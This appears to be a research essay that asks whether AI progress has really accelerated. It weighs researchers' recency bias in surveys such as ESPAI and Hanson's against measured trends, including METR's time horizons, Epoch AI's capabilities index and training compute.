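Suppose that notable events occur at a constant rate of λ per year. Somebody compiles a list today. The list includes every event from the last k years, but the chance that it includes an older event falls in proportion to the event's age t, so that the chance is k/t. The number of listed events per year at age t is then

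density = λ × k/t = c/t, where c = λk

The typical gap between one listed event and the next is the inverse of the density:

gap = t/c

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(gap) = log(t) − log(c)

Plotting the logarithm of the gap against the logarithm of age gives a straight line with a slope of 1. The gaps shrink steadily towards the present, even though the true rate never changed.

The table shows this calculation for one notable event every ten years (λ = 0.1) and a list that is complete for the last 30 years (k = 30), so c = 3.

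| Years before the list was made | Chance of being listed | True gap (years) | Gap on the list (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 |

The chance of being listed should fall with age for ordinary reasons. Records disappear, readers are more likely to have heard of recent developments, and authors lump old ones together. "Agriculture" covers thousands of separate discoveries over several millennia, while the telephone, the radio and the computer each get an entry. The fall need not follow k/t exactly. If the chance falls faster or more slowly, as some other power of age, the line is still straight but has a different slope.

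As a rough comparison, suppose influential people were spread evenly over the last thousand years. The past century would then supply 10% of the names if students listed them evenly, and 49% if students forgot earlier people at the rate the table assumes. It actually supplied 78%. Students may forget faster than the table assumes, or the twentieth century, with two world wars and a far larger population, may have had more than its share of influential people. The percentages alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

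### Kurzweil's charts

The best-known chart of this kind is in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. It plots milestones from the origin of life through the first mammals, agriculture and printing to the personal computer. One axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred and the other how long the next one took to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil took this as evidence that evolution, and then technology, has been speeding up all along and will soon be too fast for unaided humans to follow.

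He anticipated the complaint that he had picked milestones to suit his argument, and answered it with a second chart combining fifteen lists from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about particular events, but all of them show the same downward trend.

Combining fifteen lists is a good answer to the charge that Kurzweil chose his own evidence, but it doesn't correct for the fading of older events. Like averaging survey answers, it doesn't remove a shared bias, and modern authors all look back from roughly the same moment. If each list is less likely to include older events, fifteen lists will produce the same straight line as one, with less scatter. The lists are also less independent than they appear, because compilers of reference works read each other's work.

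The shape of the line is itself suspicious, because a density of c/t goes to infinity when t reaches zero, the day the list was made. A historian with the same habits who made such a list in 1900 would have found events crowding together towards 1900. Ordinary exponential growth in the rate of invention gives gaps that shrink by a fixed percentage each year, which is a curve on Kurzweil's axes. Only a rate that really was heading for infinity at about the date of the chart would produce the same line as a fading memory. Old lists could help to decide between these two explanations. If the crowding moves forward with each new list, and the decades that used to look crowded thin out, then it comes from the way people compile the lists.

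Part of the pattern in Kurzweil's milestone chart is real. Fossils show that single-celled life lasted for billions of years before animals appeared, and that humans took up farming only in the last small part of their existence. Those intervals don't result from encyclopaedists forgetting older events. The argument about lists also doesn't apply to Kurzweil's charts of measured quantities, such as how much computation a dollar buys. Within the milestone chart, the argument is stronger for the last few centuries, which matter most to his forecast, than for the oldest part.

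The same arithmetic applies to the advances a researcher remembers. Suppose a field has moved at a constant pace, and a researcher remembers everything from the last two years, while older advances fade as above. Over a ten-year career, they will remember about 2.8 times as many advances from the second half as from the first. If they remember everything from the last five years, the ratio is 1.4. For a five-year career, the two ratios are 1.8 and exactly 1. These rates of forgetting are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI researchers, but they show that the tilt toward recent advances depends on how far back full recall extends relative to the length of the career. Respondents who have been in the field for decades should be the most affected.

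### Correcting for closeness in time

Scholars who count human achievements have known about the problem for decades. In 1979, the political scientist Rein Taagepera and the anthropologist Benjamin Colby allowed for closeness in time when they asked whether Western civilisation had grown exponentially or in waves. In principle, one can do this simply by dividing each count by the chance that an event of that age gets onto the list. In the table's example, the list shows one event per century for a period 300 years ago. Only a tenth of events that old are listed, so the corrected count is about ten per century, which matches the true rate of one every ten years.

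The chance that an event is still remembered is hard to estimate. The list itself can't provide it, because a steep fall in memory and a real rise in achievement would look the same there. One way to estimate it would be to compare old and new editions of the same encyclopaedia. An event that took up two pages in 1920 and gets two lines today gives some idea of how quickly attention fades.

Charles Murray used a cruder remedy in *Human Accomplishment* (2003), which ranks scientists and artists by the attention that reference works give them. He stopped at 1950 because he thought more recent work was too close to judge. This cut-off removes the most inflated years, but the later years that remain are still inflated relative to the earlier ones. If attention is inversely proportional to age, a writer in 2003 would have been about three times as likely to include something from 1950 as something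 equally important from 1850.

Murray's remedy of excluding recent years can't work for AI, because the field is only about seventy years old and a survey of whether progress has sped up has to include the last few years. The remaining option is to replace the list with a measurement.

### Felt leaps and measured ones

AI Impacts has tried this for older technologies. It wanted to know how often progress makes a sudden jump, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* presents the answer as a baseline for what to expect of AI. The method replaces the impression of a leap with a number. The researchers take something measurable, such as the speed of a message, work out how fast it had been improving, and ask how many years of progress at the old rate the new invention delivered at once:

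size of jump in years = progress beyond the old trend / old progress per year

If the record speed for a journey had been rising by 0.1 miles per hour each year, and a new vehicle suddenly beat the trend by 12 miles per hour, the jump would equal 120 years of progress at the earlier rate.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, in which ten events clearly produced a jump worth more than a century of earlier progress and another five clearly produced jumps worth between ten and a hundred years. The most extreme cases come from transatlantic communication. AI Impacts calculated that the first telegraph cable, in 1858, was worth 2,085 years of earlier progress in the speed of a short message, and that a second cable in 1866 was worth another 1,335. These figures are so large partly because earlier progress was so slow. For centuries a message had crossed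 the ocean only as fast as a ship could carry it, so almost any electrical method would have represented millennia of progress.

Other famous breakthroughs produced no such jump. Penicillin transformed the treatment of syphilis, but AI Impacts found that it did not put the decline in American deaths from the disease even ten years ahead of the earlier trend. AI Impacts also does not count printing among its large, clear jumps.

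AI Impacts was looking for jumps, and Grace mentions in a note that it promised bounties to people who sent them in. The 37 trends are therefore ones where somebody thought a jump was likely, and the share with large jumps should be higher than among technologies chosen at random. Even so, that share is about a third. *a prior for technological discontinuities* quotes it as 32% and sets it beside a separate count of 50 technologies, 12 of which (24%) looked like big discontinuities to its author. The author guesses that a stricter investigation might confirm only one in three of those, which would leave 8%, but even the unadjusted 24% is below AI Impacts' figure.

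These results give limited reason to doubt impressions of sudden progress. AI Impacts designed its search to find jumps, but most of the trends it examined had no large, clear one. Sudden progress does happen, though, so a researcher who reports a leap may be right. AI Impacts also didn't ask anyone how big each advance had seemed at the time, so its results can't measure the gap between impressions and the record.

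Gradual progress can also be a real shock to people who encounter it late. European ships improved gradually over several centuries, but the Aztecs encountered the result all at once. Someone who first tried a chatbot in the winter of 2022 was in a similar position. Their sense of a leap accurately reflected what had changed for them, but it was a poor guide to how fast the systems had been improving in the years before.

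## Researchers say their field has sped up: bias or fact?

Most AI researchers followed their field's advances as they came out, unlike people who first met the technology as a chatbot in 2022. A clear majority of them say the pace has picked up. The table gives their answers to ESPAI's question about whether progress was faster in the first or second half of their time in their area. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows that respondents can also answer that the two halves were about the same.

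| ESPAI round | Second half faster | About the same | First half faster | Second half minus first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 23% | 10% | 57 points |
| 2022 | 56% | 26% | 18% | 38 points |
| 2023 | 60% | 23% | 17% | 43 points |

Grace and colleagues report the shares for the two halves, and the other columns follow by subtraction. A table at the back of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* has slightly different figures for 2016 (65%, 24% and 11%), but the differences don't affect the argument.

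Grace and colleagues take these answers to suggest that AI progress has accelerated over the respondents' careers. If so, the field must have sped up more than once, because respondents in each round look back from a later date. The median respondent in 2016 had a six-year career, and so compared roughly 2010–2013 with 2013–2016. The median respondent in 2023 compared the two and a half years before the spring of 2021 with the two and a half years after it. AI may well have kept accelerating throughout, but people who always overrate the recent past would also report a speed-up whenever anyone asked.

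### What Hanson's veterans said

Robin Hanson's informal survey covers twenty years of progress. In August 2012, he guessed that AI work on probability had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in that time, without noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years, he saw a slowdown, because the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

Most of the others answered in the same range or below it. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Claire Cardie's 20% for natural language processing was the highest figure for any area still short of human level. Boi Faltings said machines had passed human level twenty years earlier in his area, constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable).

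AI Impacts has published two different counts of how many of these people saw acceleration. Its page on the survey gives one person, while *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, also from AI Impacts, gives 44%. AI Impacts' table of replies supports the second figure. Of the nine people whose answers on this point it records, four reported acceleration, three reported no noticeable change and two reported a slowdown. The count of one is probably left over from December 2014, when AI Impacts first published the page and Dollar was the only person in the table who had reported a speed-up.

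Most of the positive answers came late in the series. None of the three entries from 2012 reports acceleration, one of the three from May 2014 to January 2015 does, and all three from July 2015 to July 2016 do. The last three people all told Hanson that the speed-up was recent. David Kelley saw it in the last two or three years of his work on big data, Henry Kautz in the last five years of work on language, and Jeff Legault in the last five years of robotics. If the four positive answers had fallen among the nine entries at random, the last three would all be positive only about 5% of the time. But nobody chose those date ranges before seeing the answers, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

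The survey also has a more basic weakness. Hanson asked his questions in conversation, and he had already published his own answer. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggests that he may somehow have prompted modesty or agreement in the people he spoke to. She also suggests that his small sample may have happened to draw on slow subfields or on researchers who are hard to impress.

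### From fractions to dates

Hanson wanted the percentages in order to estimate when AI would reach human level. For someone who has worked in an area for T years and puts its fractional progress at f, a constant pace gives

years left = T/f − T

At a constant rate, Mitchell's estimate of 5% in twenty years implies reaching human level 20/0.05 − 20 = 380 years from 2012, or 372 years from 2020. AI Impacts did this calculation for everyone in Hanson's sample, and the median was also 372 years from 2020. The median for the 2016 ESPAI was only 36 years, based on 107 of the 111 responses. The other four came from people who thought their area had already reached human level, so the true median is slightly lower.

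The calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but a few fast-moving subfields might be enough, or AI might need a subfield that doesn't exist yet. The answers are also not very consistent. Machine learning as a whole should not reach human level before its parts do, but in the 2016 ESPAI, people who named machine learning or deep learning as their area implied 32 more years, while people who named something narrower, such as robotics, implied 44.

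In January 2015, before the first ESPAI, Grace noted that experts asked directly for a date expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years, but Hanson's fractions implied centuries. One of her explanations was that the two questions prompt different ways of thinking. People asked when their own project will finish tend to imagine the steps ahead, which psychologists call the inside view, and guess too early. Extrapolating from past progress, the outside view, is often more accurate. On that explanation, the dates were too optimistic and the fractions were the better guide.

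ESPAI put both questions to the same kind of sample, and most of the gap between the answers disappeared. In 2016, the median direct forecast for HLMI and the median extrapolation were both 36 years from 2020. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a median extrapolation of 19 years and a direct forecast of 24. The forecast for full automation of labor, at 93 years, was still far from both. The type of question can't explain a gap that mostly disappears in a larger survey. Hanson's respondents must have differed in some other way, and the most obvious explanation is that they had all been in the field for about twenty years.

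At Hanson's suggestion, AI Impacts sorted the 2016 ESPAI answers by experience and found a steep gradient:

| Years in the area | Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 69 | 24 |
| 10 or more | 38 | 86 |
| 20 or more | 8 | 142 |

The eight people in the last row are also part of the row above.

### Why veterans extrapolate to later dates

AI Impacts offers two explanations for the gradient. Most of the progress may have happened recently, so veterans are averaging in many slow years, or newer researchers may overestimate how significant progress is. Only the second would be a distortion. A worked example shows that the first can produce the gradient by itself.

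Suppose that ability in some area doubles every five years, stands at 20 points today, and will count as human-level at 100. Three researchers remember everything perfectly, and they started 5, 10 and 20 years ago. Each extrapolates in the way described above. With A for ability when they started, B for ability now and C for human level, the formula can also be written as

years left = (C − B) / [(B − A)/T]

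which is the distance that remains divided by the average speed the researcher has seen. All three have the same 80 points left to cover, but they have seen different average speeds.

| Years in the area | Ability at the start | Share of the distance covered | Average speed (points per year) | Extrapolated years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 11% | 2.0 | 40 |
| 10 | 5 | 16% | 1.5 | 53 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 19% | 0.94 | 85 |

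The veteran's estimate is more than twice the newcomer's, although neither has misremembered anything. Both are far too late. Ability will reach 100 when it has grown fivefold, which takes 5 × log₂(5) = 11.6 years. Even someone who ignored the past and used today's exact speed, about 2.8 points a year, would estimate 29 years. In this example, the newcomer's estimate is more accurate than the veteran's, even though the newcomer seems carried away by recent progress.

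The gap in the survey is wider than in the example. Counted from 2016, when people answered, the least experienced group implied 28 years and the most experienced 146, about five times as long. Acceleration alone can explain only a limited gap, because within one area a veteran has seen at least as much total progress as a newcomer. A veteran whose career is five times as long must therefore have seen an average speed at least a fifth of the newcomer's. If typical careers in the two groups were 5 and 25 years, acceleration could just about explain the survey's gap, but only if nearly all the progress came in the last five years. That isn't far-fetched for 2016, four years after AlexNet won the image-recognition contest. The veterans may also have worked in older and slower areas, and a median from eight people could easily be off by decades.

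The rival explanation can stand alone only if newcomers see the field moving five times as fast as veterans do, because at a constant pace, people in the same area with perfect memories would all arrive at the same date. Veterans could account for some of that difference, since they may have forgotten how little their systems could do when they began. But this forgetting has only a moderate effect in the example. A veteran who remembers the starting point as 5 instead of 1.25 extrapolates to 107 years instead of 85.

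If newcomers did overrate progress and based their forecasts on that impression, they should also expect HLMI sooner than senior researchers do. In the 2016 data, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no reliable link between seniority and HLMI dates: one standard deviation more seniority went with a date about 10% further away, which was within the margin of error. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of time in the field among 208 people. So either newcomers don't overrate progress by much, which would weaken the case that researchers' sense of the pace is distorted, or researchers don't rely on their own experience of the pace when they give a date, which would weaken the case that such a distortion affects their forecasts.

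A small change to the questionnaire, asking everyone to estimate their area's progress over the same five years, could separate the two explanations of the gradient. If progress really was concentrated in those years, newcomers and veterans in the same area should roughly agree, but if newcomers overrate it, they should give higher estimates than veterans.

### Steady growth that is also faster growth

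The question of whether progress has sped up doesn't specify a scale for measuring it, so two researchers who agree on all the facts may answer differently. Suppose ability rose from 5 to 10 in the first half of the last ten years and from 10 to 20 in the second. A researcher who counts points will say the second half was faster, because it brought 10 points rather than 5, while one who counts doublings will say the pace was about the same, because ability doubled in each half.

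Grace suggested in 2015 that researchers may expect steady exponential growth without thinking of it as acceleration, and then use a different scale when they estimate what share of the distance the field has covered. In ESPAI, the acceleration question comes directly after the one about distance, which may lead people to think in percentage points rather than doublings. Hanson had asked about noticeable acceleration, which sounds more like a change in the growth rate. These different readings of the question could explain part of the gap between 67% in ESPAI and 44% in his survey.

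Grace and colleagues' inference therefore needs a qualification. If 60% of researchers report faster progress, each year probably now adds more than the last, but the doubling time hasn't necessarily become shorter. A researcher who reported a speed-up could be right even if benchmark results plotted on a logarithmic scale formed a straight line.

Exponential growth should also be easier to notice over a longer career. With a doubling time of five years, the second half of a career brings 1.4 times as many points as the first half if the career lasts 5 years, twice as many if it lasts 10, and four times as many if it lasts 20. A fourfold increase is hard to miss, so the veterans who told Hanson in 2012 that they had noticed no acceleration were presumably either counting in doublings or working in areas that had grown much more slowly than this.

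### The argument from computing power

Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, has raised a broader objection to extrapolating from fractions, based on interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term consequences of advanced AI. He uses the example of a savings account in which one dollar, earning 10% a year, grows to $10 billion in about 241 years. The saver reaches $1 billion, a tenth of the target, after 217 years. Multiplying by ten at that point, as the fractional method does, gives an estimated total of 2,174 years, but the saver needs only 24 more. The method works if the saver measures progress by the logarithm of their wealth. They are then a tenth of the way at $10, after 24 years, and multiplying by ten gives the right answer.

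AI resembles the account because its inputs have grown exponentially. In the twenty years before Hanson's survey, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. To say that AI needs another 372 years at the same pace is to assume that this growth also continues for 372 years. Xu made a rough estimate of the result:

- The world economy, growing at 3.5% a year, would become more than 100,000 (10⁵) times larger, and spending on the largest AI system could grow with it.
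- The price of computing, falling tenfold every 7.7 years, would drop by a factor of about 10⁴⁸.
- The largest system could therefore use about 10⁵³ times as much computing as GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, so the total would be around 10⁷⁶.

Ordinary computers could not perform that many operations even with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth. The figure is also vastly greater than any reasonable estimate of the computation involved in the evolution of animals and humans. Since evolution produced human intelligence, it is hard to believe that engineers would need so much more computation. Xu concludes that the fractions must rise faster as resources grow, so that the last few multiplications of computing power cover much of the distance to human level. He compares this with the evolution of the brain. Most people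 would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as much less than 90% of the way to human level, yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolutionary time had passed.

Someone might answer that computing power isn't what holds AI back, and that nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with an unlimited supply. Hanson would probably reply differently. He has suggested that most improvements in algorithms depend on better hardware, because researchers can test more ideas on faster machines, and he expects exponential growth in hardware to bring roughly steady gains in what AI can do. On that view, each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same small gain. Human-level AI might then really need tens more of these increases, and Hanson could accept Xu's arithmetic without finding the result absurd.

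ESPAI includes a question that bears on this disagreement. It asks respondents how much less progress AI would have made over ten years if the cost of computing hardware had fallen only 5-fold instead of 20-fold. If progress depended only on hardware and each doubling of the computing a dollar buys added the same amount of progress, the answer would be 1 − log(5)/log(20), or 46% less. If progress were proportional to the computing a dollar buys, it would be about 75% less. AI Impacts reports a median answer of 50% in 2016, and its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 60% in the next round. Both are closer to Hanson's picture than to proportionality. But respondents thought several other inputs were important too, and in 2023 so many people answered 0% or 100% to questions of this type that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood them.

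Language is a better test, because the long extrapolations have already failed there. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% implied that machines would take 80 more years to match people at natural language processing, and Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% implied 180. Grace and colleagues note that by spring 2024 the AI Index, a yearly review of the field, had reported that AI surpassed human performance on several benchmarks, including some for English understanding. Benchmarks cover only part of what people do with language, but at Cardie's rate the field would have moved only about another tenth of the way to human performance by then. The advances also came with enormous increases in computing, as one would expect from Xu's account.

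However, Xu's argument doesn't support every early forecast. For some years, computing for the largest AI systems had been growing about tenfold a year, and nobody can keep that up for thirty years. If the growth in inputs slows, progress may slow too, and extrapolating from the fast years would then give too early a date.

### What bias alone would predict

One hypothesis is that AI has progressed at a constant pace and researchers report a speed-up only because of how they remember the past. In its simplest version, this hypothesis predicts that researchers with careers of similar length should report acceleration equally often in every year and every area, because human memory does not change between surveys. If the reports reflect real changes in pace, they should vary with events in the field.

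Some of the difference between the three ESPAI rounds could be chance. For a share p among n people, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the margin of error is about twice that. About 111 people answered the set of questions on fractional progress in 2016, so that year's 67% has a margin of about 9 points. Each respondent sees only a random selection of the questions, so presumably far fewer than the full 738 answered this one in 2022. If 200 did, the fall from 67% to 56% is about as large as its margin of error. The last column of the first table uses both shares, and its fall from 57 to 38 points exceeds the margin of about 16. The rise from 38 to 43 points between 2022 and 2023 could easily be chance.

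This is moderate evidence that the balance of answers fell after 2016, contrary to the simplest form of the hypothesis. A change in who responded might still explain the fall. In 2022, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey and says it repeated the questions they had received before, so it could check this.

The small rise in 2023 is harder to reconcile with salience. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so if vivid recent events strongly affect how researchers compare the two halves of their careers, the effect should have appeared in 2023. Yet the share who said progress was faster in the second half rose by only 4 points and stayed below its 2016 level. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol two months before the 2016 survey, but it would be odd if that had swayed researchers more than ChatGPT did. Arrival forecasts did move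 sharply between 2022 and 2023, so the year's events affected some judgments far more than others.

Hanson's survey also fits poorly with bias as the whole explanation. If researchers forget old advances faster than recent ones, people with twenty years of experience should be especially likely to report acceleration. None of his entries from 2012 reported any, though a recency effect would have led those veterans to see a speed-up in the years just before. By 2015 and 2016, people with equally long careers were describing a speed-up that had begun within the previous few years. The field had changed in between, as neural networks spread rapidly after AlexNet.

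Between May 2014 and January 2015, Dollar reported acceleration in robotic grasping, while Timothy Meese reported a slowdown in research on early human vision and Francesca Rossi reported one in constraint reasoning. A memory bias that affects everyone should have pushed all three towards reporting acceleration. The survey has only nine entries, so it can't measure how large such a bias is, but it shows that experienced researchers can report a slowdown in their own field.

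Factors other than memory could make a majority of researchers report a speed-up. Young researchers tend to join areas that are taking off, so their answers may be accurate for those areas but too high for AI as a whole. A career of five or six years also typically begins with a doctorate. Someone who spent the first half learning the subject and the second half publishing in it may easily mistake their own growing knowledge for progress in the field. That error would produce much the same majority in every round, even if everyone correctly remembered when each advance happened and how large it was.

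Another survey suggests how large a bias would have to be to account for the whole reported speed-up. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. They reported 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, which are gains of 30% and 100%. METR suspects these figures are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that AI's perceived effect on productivity differs from its actual effect. But if people exaggerated the gain by the same proportion in both years, the true gain still more than tripled. For it to have stayed level, they must have exaggerated the gain over three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Respondents also forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, a smaller rise than in the year before, so they did not simply project the recent surge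 forward.

The most direct control would be to ask scientists outside AI the same question ESPAI asked, preferably in a field where the record shows a slowdown. The search for new classes of antibiotics would be a good choice, because researchers found most of them decades ago. If antibiotic researchers were as likely as AI researchers to say that the second half of their career was faster, ESPAI's result would be very weak evidence that AI progress sped up. Suppose instead that 40% of them chose the second half and 15% the first, a difference of 25 points. Subtracting that from the 43-point difference in the 2023 ESPAI would leave 18 points that a shared bias could not explain. Even this would be a cautious estimate for AI, because the antibiotic researchers would have reported a speed-up despite a real slowdown.

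## What measured AI progress shows

Benchmark scores are recorded when the tests are run, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. If scores rose faster when researchers said progress was speeding up, there is less reason to attribute those judgments to memory errors. Two measures cover enough years to be useful for this comparison, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

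### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. METR measures time horizons on tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that about four professionals typically attempt each task, and that METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI tries every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

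METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance that the AI succeeds at a task that takes a person t minutes, α is higher for more capable AIs, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. With invented values of α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same AI would succeed at about 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks.

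The time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) then enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend:

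| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time has therefore become much shorter. The 131-day estimate has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, just below the interval of 162 to 223 days for the whole record on the original tasks. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate, which is based on fewer models.

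METR's time horizon trend doesn't depend much on how METR timed its human testers. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain timings, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3.

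By May 2026, the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

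### Epoch AI's index and the break in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (37, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*) and doesn't require timing how long humans take on tasks. It estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the AIs together, so two systems can be compared even if they took different benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

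Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best scores on its capabilities index up to some date and another to those after it. The best fit puts the break in April 2024, when progress went from about 8 points a year to about 15. The index goes back only to December 2021, and its values before 2023 are very uncertain, so the evidence for the slower earlier pace is weak. Epoch AI also reports a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

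Epoch AI ran a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots off to infinity, using only the data up to a given date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a curve that bends only because it is flexible enough to follow random variation. On three of four measures (ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), a single straight line predicted less well than curves that allowed for a speed-up. The best predictor used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for all other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

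The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that AI companies had not trained their models for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would be hard to detect.

The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, five months after the break in ECI. The break's date is estimated from a handful of record-setting models and could easily be wrong by that much, but other changes in training may also have contributed to the break.

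Progress may have sped up again since then, at least at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR estimates that progress there, measured with Anthropic's own version of ECI, has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so this near-doubling would come on top of the one in 2024. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rates as most informative.

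### Steady on one scale, accelerating on another

Growth in a quantity that doubles as fast as METR's time horizon looks very different when measured in absolute gains than when measured in doublings. Suppose a time horizon starts at one minute and doubles every 196 days for five years.

| Year | Horizon (minutes) | Minutes gained that year | Doublings that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.86 |
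| 2 | 13 | 9.6 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 48 | 35 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 175 | 127 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 638 | 463 | 1.86 |

The horizon is a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale, but on an ordinary scale it stays near zero for three years and then rises steeply. The second half of the five years adds 25 times as many minutes as the first, even though the doubling time is constant.

The speed-up since 2023 shows even on a logarithmic scale, where the line bends upwards because the doublings now come faster. One could still invent a third scale that straightens the line. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale for general capability has equal units. A gain from 130 to 140 on ECI need not be the same amount of progress as one from 140 to 150, just as the steps between IQ scores depend on how the test's designers built the scale.

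But a scale would make the recent pace look steady only if it counted a doubling in length among long tasks for less than half as much as a doubling among short ones. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest it should count for more. They estimated how difficult each task is for AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

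This finding does weaken the evidence for 2023 and 2024. The best models crossed the easy stretch as the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in early 2023 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which would have shortened the doubling time without any extra gain in ability. But the rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, was entirely above the easy stretch, and it amounts to one doubling every 113 days. Two models with wide margins of error can't establish a trend, but this is much faster than the long-run figure of 196 days.

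### What computing power adds

Neither measure covers the years before 2019. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, has a much longer record. In 2022, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Over ten years, the older rate multiplies compute by 64 and the newer one by about a million.

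Compute is an input, so its growth doesn't show how much more the systems could do. If each doubling adds a similar gain in ability, as Hanson's view of hardware suggests, the pace of progress should have more than tripled around 2010. The pace rose by less if researchers need ever more compute for the same gain. Compute can also produce short spurts of progress. Todd suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute, which companies couldn't sustain, might explain one recent jump in results.

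### Benchmarks chosen in hindsight

Test designers prefer tests that current AIs can partly do, because a test that every system fails or every system passes can't be used to compare them. Designers therefore drop solved tests and write new ones in areas where AI is improving, which could produce a recency effect in the benchmarks themselves.

Suppose that in every two-year period AI improves by 10 points at two of ten skills, a different two each time, and not at all at the rest. Average progress across the ten skills is a constant 2 points per period. In 2026, designers write tests for the two skills that have improved since 2024 and run older systems on those tests. The scores are flat until 2024 and climb steeply afterwards. Like the lists of great inventions, these tests make a constant pace look like acceleration.

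The real indices have some protection because they keep results from older models and from a range of tests. But their estimates still depend on which tests they include. When METR enlarged its task set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were largely the same. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Epoch AI also keeps adding tests. It began tracking 22 more in the summer of 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) mentions seven that feed into ECI.

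ECI and METR's horizon therefore confirm each other less strongly than they appear to. Lewis argues that a shared flaw in measurement could explain why both sped up in 2024. AI companies can train models on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks, and by 2024 they were doing so heavily in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in those two areas. The gains there are real but may exceed those in other work.

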